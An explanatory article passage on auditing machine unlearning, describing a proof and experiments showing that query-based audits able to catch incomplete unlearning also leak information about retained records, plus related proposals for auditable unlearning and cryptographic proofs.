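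Suppose the developer carries out half of the unlearning, ρ is 0.5, and the retained record's pull is a fifth as strong as the forget set's. Then κ is 0.2. If the auditor makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time, β is at least 0.18, ignoring the error terms. An auditor who would otherwise be right about that record half the time would then be right at least 59% of the time.

The reason is clearest when the forget set is a single record. To verify its removal, the auditor must detect that record's effect on the model's answers. An auditor who can do that can also detect the effect of a similar record that the developer kept.

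The proof applies to models whose training objective has a single minimum, such as logistic regression, and to audits whose queries don't depend on the retained record in question. An auditor could in principle choose queries that reveal nothing about the people whose records remain, but would need to know those records to do so.

In experiments with logistic regression, most retained records had a ρ close to zero and faced little risk, but a few were far more exposed. When the forget set was up to a tenth of the data, the auditor's advantage on the most exposed record was at least 0.2 × (1 − α − α′). Larger forget sets gave more protection, as κ fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their size.

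Tang and colleagues found the same tension in neural networks, where the proof doesn't apply. They trained 128 networks on shoppers' purchase records and 32 on CIFAR-10 images, then unlearned part of the data with gradient ascent or SalUn. To imitate a dishonest developer, they stopped some runs early. As the auditor sent more queries, it made fewer mistakes but also learned more about a retained record. SalUn leaked more than gradient ascent at the same audit error. Deleting images from a single class also exposed that class's remaining images more than deleting images at random did.

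Adding noise to the answers doesn't improve the trade-off. The noise makes both the retained record and incomplete unlearning harder to detect, and the auditor can cancel it out by sending more queries. Slight over-forgetting creates the same conflict as slight under-forgetting. With severe over-forgetting, the bound no longer guarantees any leak, because the model's answers are close to random.

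Tang and colleagues conclude that an audit based only on queries cannot both catch incomplete unlearning and keep the retained records private. That is too strong for most records, since the guaranteed leak is close to zero when ρ is. The leak also shrinks as the dataset grows, because one record's effect on the model's answers is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. But a small deletion becomes harder to verify at the same rate, so a larger dataset doesn't remove the conflict between verification and privacy.

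The people whose records remain in the data therefore need their own checks. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) proposes separate privacy criteria for unlearned and retained records, and finds that most existing methods don't protect them satisfactorily.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tries to make a deletion visible to an auditor but not to the public. After unlearning, further training makes it easier for an auditor who compares the original and unlearned models to tell deleted records from retained ones. A second step hides this difference in the model's answers to ordinary users, which protects against outsiders but not against a curious auditor. Altering the model to reveal a deletion may also move it further from a retrained model.

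Cryptographic proofs that the developer carried out the unlearning would remove the need to query the model. Tang and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could forge such proofs, and that any gradients or parameters released as evidence could let an auditor reconstruct training examples. They recommend combining the proofs with differential privacy in both training and unlearning. Nobody has yet built an audit that catches dishonest developers, resists forgery and reveals nothing about the people whose data remains in the training set.
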